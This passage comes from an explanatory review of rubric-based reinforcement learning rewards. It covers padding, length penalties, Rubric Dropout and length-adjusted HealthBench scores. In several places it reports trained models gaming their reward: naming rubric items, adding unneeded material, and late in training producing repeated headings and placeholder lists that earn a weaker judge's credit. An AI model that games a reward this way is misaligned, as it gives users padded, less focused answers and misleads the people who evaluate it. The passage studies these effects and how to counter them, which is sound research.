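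The researchers repeated two of their medical edits on 300 training prompts in each of the other fields. One edit named a rubric item without explaining it, and the other added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. The table shows the average change in the additive reward, in points out of 100, and the change in the share of answers that passed the check for unnecessary material.

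| Field | Reward for naming | Reward for added substance | Change in pass rate after naming | Change in pass rate after adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −17.0 | −25.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −26.8 | −31.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −29.2 | −33.6 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | −25.6 | −37.5 |

In dialogue, naming an item earned 13% as much as substance, a much smaller share than in medicine. In writing and science, the effect of naming was too small to distinguish from zero. One science criterion requires deriving a threshold energy, the minimum energy a particle reaction needs, from the four-momentum invariant, so an answer can't meet it just by mentioning threshold energy. In 195 of the 300 science answers, naming an item didn't change the reward, compared with 37 in medicine.

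Adding substance earned reward in every field, but it lowered scores on the check for unnecessary material more than naming did. Correct information can therefore raise the reward and still make an answer less focused. The researchers think this explains the loss in science, where naming earned no reward. In medicine, both naming and adding substance earned reward.

These results explain why medicine did worst, but not the order of science, dialogue and writing. Both kinds of addition earned less reward in science than in dialogue, yet appropriateness fell further in science. Added substance earned more reward in writing than in dialogue, and writing had the largest drop on the check for unnecessary material, yet its appropriateness rose. The edits show what the reward encouraged before training, but the trained models may have learned to add quite different material.

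The science model was also tested on different kinds of questions from those it trained on. It trained on the science collection of Gunjal and colleagues, who chose prompts to match the subject categories of GPQA-Diamond. The appropriateness score used ResearchQA, whose questions are about findings in the research literature. This difference could be another reason for the lost focus, because working through every step may suit a physics problem better than a question about the literature.

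### Inside the answer or at the end

Both edits in the previous experiment added text to the end of an answer, where it may look more like an afterthought. The researchers therefore tried placing the same material inside the answer. They compared pairs in which the two versions had grown by similar amounts.

Where the material was placed made little difference to the reward in medicine or science. With the additive reward, medical answers gained 41.4 points when the material came at the end and 40.3 when it was inside the answer. Science answers gained 19.5 and 18.4 points, respectively. In writing and dialogue, answers with the material inside gained 4 to 12 points more, but they were also about 14% to 17% longer, which could account for the difference.

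The researchers conclude that the amount of material matters much more than its position. The test supports this only tentatively:

- They matched the pairs after making the edits, and only 12% to 36% of prompts had a usable pair. This selected unusually short original answers in medicine and unusually long ones in the other fields.
- They had planned to make answers 50% longer, but the edits made them 68% to 105% longer.
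- The matched sets contained only 35 to 108 answers, so the differences between fields are uncertain.

The figures above also measure changes in reward. A reader may find an explanation easier to follow when it appears next to the point it explains, even if the training judge gives it the same credit at the end of the answer.

### Why writing improved

The writing model improved on every measure in the study. It won nearly all the blind comparisons, and its score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative-writing benchmark. The researchers leave the reason open but suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of adding it to the end. In the placement test, the reward barely depended on position, which gives this idea little support but doesn't rule it out, because nobody measured where the trained model put its new material.

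A simpler possibility is that the users wanted more text. In *WritingBench* (2025), 214 of the 1,239 requests specify a length. If someone asks for a 2,000-word report and the untrained model writes 600 words, adding another thousand may improve the answer. The training criteria may also encourage longer answers, since Li and colleagues allow RubricHub's criteria to cover requirements such as word count. But longer writing didn't always score higher. A model fine-tuned on example answers wrote 19% to 55% more than the ProRubric model but scored lower on both writing benchmarks.

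The criteria may also have rewarded better prose. A writing rubric can include qualities of the whole text, which a model can't achieve just by mentioning them. *POLARIS* (2026), a project that trained small models to write long stories, scored the stories partly on predictability and cliché. Adding a scene won't make a plot less predictable unless the scene changes the story. The low reward for naming in the writing experiment fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the model had just written longer texts with more in them.

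The appropriateness score may also favor the trained model in this field. Its criteria suit factual answers better than stories. A story has few factual claims to sort into certain and uncertain, and it is hard to say which scenes are supplementary. Without scores for each criterion, it is unclear whether the 16-point gain reflects better focus, closer attention to the request or a judge's uneven use of the criteria. The blind comparisons make a real improvement likely, but they don't identify its cause.

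The rubrics also differed between fields. Science averaged 7.5 criteria per question, with graded levels of importance and some negative weights, while the other three fields had 27 to 32 positive criteria. The researchers caution that four fields are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric. The number of criteria can't be the whole explanation, because medicine and writing both had long rubrics but opposite results. Training on the same prompts with both kinds of rubric would test this more directly. The science experiment by Ryu and colleagues comes closest, since it used RubricHub's rubrics and an OpenAI judge also usually ranked its ResearchQA answers below the originals. The task may therefore matter more than the rubric collection in science, but the two studies also used different starting models and training judges.

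## Length penalties in training and length-adjusted scores

Judges disagreed about the longer science answers partly because each applied a different standard for how long was too long. A developer can set that standard in advance with an explicit length penalty. Goel and colleagues took a full point off any research plan over 750 words, and Chen and colleagues based their penalty on a target length for each request. The ProRubric study used output limits and KL penalties, which were less direct ways to shorten answers. A length penalty can also apply after training, as a deduction from the test score.

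### Charging for each token of reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts sound, on multiple-choice questions about audio clips. In one clip, footsteps crunch through dry plants, and the model must choose between "aquatic", "at sea", "field" and "woods". The model writes out its reasoning, which the rubric grades, and then picks an option. For this clip, one criterion requires the reasoning to rule out the two water options because no water is audible.

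The reward has four parts:

$$R = 0.9A + 0.1F + 0.5S + 0.15\left(1 - \frac{n}{256}\right)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the chosen option is correct, $F$ is 1 if the response follows the required format, $S$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning. Each token therefore lowers the reward by about 0.0006. Training keeps at most five criteria per question. With five equally weighted criteria, each adds 0.1 to the reward, so meeting another one raises the total only if it takes fewer than about 170 extra tokens. A correct answer adds as much reward as about 1,500 tokens take away. Since the output limit is 1,024 tokens, giving up a correct answer to shorten the reasoning never raises the reward.

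The length penalty matters most on questions the model already answers reliably. If all eight sampled responses pick the right option and meet the same criteria, they differ only in length, and GRPO favors the shorter ones, however small the difference.

Yu and colleagues compared three setups over 400 training steps:

- With ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the correct option and the format, the average output shrank almost to nothing.
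- With the rubric reward but no charge for length, output kept growing and became increasingly unstable.
- With both, length stayed within a narrow band.

The paper calls the growth unbounded, although the output limit would eventually have stopped it. The first two setups differed in whether they used a rubric reward, so that reward is the likely cause. Few of the medical experiments allow such a direct comparison, because nearly all their training runs used rubrics. The growth happened even though the system could add negative criteria for flaws it detected in the model's responses.

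The experiment penalizes the length of the reasoning, not the final answer, which is only the chosen option. It therefore can't show whether a similar penalty would keep a medical answer short without removing something the patient needs.

Padding an answer doesn't raise multiple-choice accuracy, so accuracy can show whether the extra reasoning helped. The table gives accuracy in percent on three audio benchmarks. Every row except the first uses the rubric reward.

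| Weight on length | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no rubric | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| 0 | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.4 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| 0.10 | 77.7 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| 0.15 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.20 | 77.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 |

The best penalty setting beat the run with no length penalty by about one point, so the model evidently didn't need the longer reasoning. The evidence that the penalty improved accuracy is weaker. MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each, so the gains there are 8 and 12 questions. A small penalty also did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests, which suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effect.

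### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to discourage padding, which is to reward it less reliably. The reward has no term for length. At each training step, the system ignores a random share of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the usual weighted score from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The training judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

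On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favors. It makes the reward noisier, especially for an answer whose advantage rests on one criterion. Suppose that each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden. An answer that leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion loses its whole lead half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria has the same average lead, but loses all of it only one time in 16. For an unnormalized lead $u$, the variance that dropout adds is

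$$\text{Var}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

where $f$ is the share of criteria hidden, $w_k$ is a criterion's weight, and $d_k$ is how far the answer's verdict on it differs from the group's average. The two answers in the example have variances of 4 and 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might discourage tricks aimed at one criterion, not as an established mechanism.

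A long answer that earns a little credit across the whole rubric has a steadier advantage than a short one that gets a single important point right, so this argument doesn't favor short answers. Dropout could therefore make the model less likely to use a stock phrase without reducing its incentive to cover many points.

One of the printed medical rubrics calls for a brief answer but also includes requirements that are hard to meet briefly. The user asks only at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. Two of the rubric's 16 criteria call for a brief answer that stays on the age range. Others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and two uses each of two technical names for the injury.

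Many criteria also repeat one another, so hiding one may leave a near copy in place. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is hidden independently half the time, all three are hidden only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so all three are hidden half the time. In the elbow example, the two criteria on brevity fall into the same group, so the system always hides them together.

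Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested the models every 20 steps. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the test answers against the benchmarks' rubrics. The table shows the average scores it gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600, for medicine (HealthBench-Hard) and science (ResearchQA).

| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
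|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually helped, most clearly in science. It also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected. For the 8B model with half the criteria hidden, that share fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

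However, dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the 8B science model reached 67.5 near step 200 and then lost more than 21 points. With dropout, which hid half the criteria, it peaked at 69.8 and then lost 16 points. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than 600 steps with dropout, but a developer would need the stronger judge's scores to know when to stop, and that judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

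The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every setup was run only once. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with ordinary dropout hiding half the criteria. One run scored 26.2, three points above the run without dropout, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below it. Two Block Dropout runs in the same setting scored closer together, at 25.1 and 25.9. In the paper's main comparison, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and field, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest of those gains comes from a comparison with the lower-scoring of the two ordinary dropout runs.

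Late in training without dropout, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. In science, all of these late answers reached the output limit. Answers from the dropout runs were more varied. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and on science prompts it averaged 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. Most of the gains also came from criteria that call for content. With half the criteria hidden, the 8B science model met comparison criteria 55.9% of the time, up from 41.9%.

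The paper doesn't report how long the dropout answers were, so it is unclear whether dropout shortened them. Answers can be more varied and just as long. The stronger judge also graded against a rubric, and nobody compared whole answers without one. The results are good evidence that dropout reduced empty statements made to earn rubric credit, but they provide little evidence about whether the answers still contained too much.

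### The length-adjusted HealthBench score

In testing, the price takes the form of a deduction. OpenAI introduced one with HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 conversations that clinicians had with a chat assistant. The adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the ordinary rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ is the penalty per character. An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points, and shorter ones gain a few. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) notes that HealthBench Professional uses a penalty of 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, so another 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 points out of 100. For HealthBench-Hard the penalty is 7.84 × 10⁻⁵, or 7.8 points per 1,000 characters.

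The formula penalizes a sentence telling parents to take their child to hospital as much as an equally long one wishing them well, so it doesn't detect padding. It measures whether the extra text as a whole added enough rubric credit to offset the length penalty.

Adjusting for length made a large difference in a direct comparison of two rubric rewards. The developers of a 31-billion-parameter medical model trained it for 200 steps with additive aggregation and, separately, with a judge that gave one holistic score for the whole rubric. The lengths below are inferred from the gap between the ordinary and adjusted scores.

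| Test | Measure | Additive | One holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Ordinary score | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Adjusted score | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Implied length (characters) | 8,700 | 4,400 |
| HealthBench Professional | Ordinary score | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | Adjusted score | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | Implied length (characters) | 10,100 | 5,600 |

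Additive aggregation scored higher on both tests before the length adjustment and lower on both after it. This result doesn't depend much on the exact size of the length penalty. On HealthBench-Hard, the additive model scored 5.7 points higher before adjustment with answers about 4,300 characters longer, so it would keep its lead only if the penalty were below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per character, a sixth of the actual penalty. On HealthBench Professional, the threshold is about a third of the actual penalty.

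During training, the model graded by summed scores met 89.6% of the positive criteria, and the model graded holistically met 72.9%. The developers suggest that a holistic judge stops raising the grade once more detail no longer changes its overall assessment, while a summed score adds points for every further criterion met. Holistic grading had a smaller effect on length in the ProRubric study, where it shortened medical answers by less than a tenth rather than by half. The two experiments used different starting models, judges and rubrics.

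The developers chose holistic grading for that stage, but rubric rewards are only one influence on the length of the finished model's answers. They first trained a specialist model for medical conversations on example answers, then with the holistic rubric score, and finally with an additive score on criteria written during training. They then trained the finished model to follow this specialist and others that had learned to answer exam questions and make diagnoses. The finished model's answers averaged about 4,100 characters on HealthBench-Hard and 4,400 on HealthBench Professional, compared with about 1,700 and 3,100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

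The finished medical model scored 51.5 on HealthBench-Hard with written-out reasoning, and GPT-5.6-sol scored 36.1. Adjusting for the lengths given above lowers the medical model's score by about 16 points, to roughly 35, and raises GPT-5.6-sol's by about 2, to roughly 38.5, which puts GPT-5.6-sol ahead. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6-sol already led by 66.5 to 59.2, and the adjustment widens its lead by about 4 points.

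### How the price changes the result

The medical run at Scale AI shows how a moderate increase in length can look good or bad depending on the price. Its average HealthBench answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Because the adjustment is linear, it applies directly to the average scores and lengths:

| Price per character | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.212 | 0.308 | +0.096 |
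| 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.210 | 0.266 | +0.056 |
| 7.84 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.207 | 0.195 | −0.012 |

With the lower penalty, more than half of the gain from training remains, while with the higher penalty, training slightly lowers the adjusted score. The penalty cancels the gain at about 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ per character, which is the gain in score divided by the number of added characters. The size of the penalty also changes which checkpoint a developer would keep. Of those reported, checkpoint 375 is best with the lower penalty and checkpoint 125 with the higher one, where it beats the untrained model by only 0.001.

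Both penalty rates were set for other sets of questions, so neither adjusted result is the true value of this run. The example shows only how much the conclusion depends on the rate. The choice of rate matters less in a more extreme case. Additive training in the ProRubric study added 5.5 points of coverage and about 8,700 characters, which would be a net loss at any rate above roughly 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ per character.

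### When shorter answers score worse

A large enough length penalty can make a model leave out things the user needs. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found signs of this in MDIA, a medical system in which several prompted language models search medical sources, reason about the case, and then write and check the answer. They built it on Google's Gemini models without further training, so its results concern how much length helps in the test, not the effects of rubric rewards.

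On HealthBench Professional, MDIA's answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute to missing clinical details that the rubrics required. If the short answers averaged 1,500 characters, the next 1,000 characters added 0.21, nearly three times the length penalty for them even at the higher HealthBench-Hard rate. Going from about 2,500 to 4,500 characters added only 0.03, less than the 0.06 that the HealthBench Professional penalty would deduct.

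These groups contain answers to different questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. In some conversations, the user tries to provoke a harmful answer, and a short refusal may be the right response but still miss rubric criteria. Earlier versions of MDIA also returned blank answers in up to 3.8% of cases, and a few of these would lower the average for the shortest group.

A similar pattern appeared when Cruz and Rey-Blanco replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the reasoning step. Answers became 35% shorter in cardiology and 13% shorter in lung medicine, and included fewer of the details that earn points on rubrics. The overall score fell by about 1.6 points, but this is within the uncertainty of the scores, and the new model may have differed in other ways.

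They then shortened the answers with new instructions that set a limit of 3,000 characters and told the system to cut filler and introductions but never drug doses, time limits or warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score from GPT-5.4 rose from 0.617 to 0.627. The paper attributes the rise to a smaller length penalty. The penalty shrank by about 0.047, so if both scores include it, the score before the deduction fell by about 0.036. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the shorter answers lower, at 0.659 against 0.677. One footnote in the paper reports this change as a rise, but the abstract and main results give the lower score to the shorter answers. Cutting more than a third of the text probably lost some rubric credit, even with instructions to keep every clinical detail.
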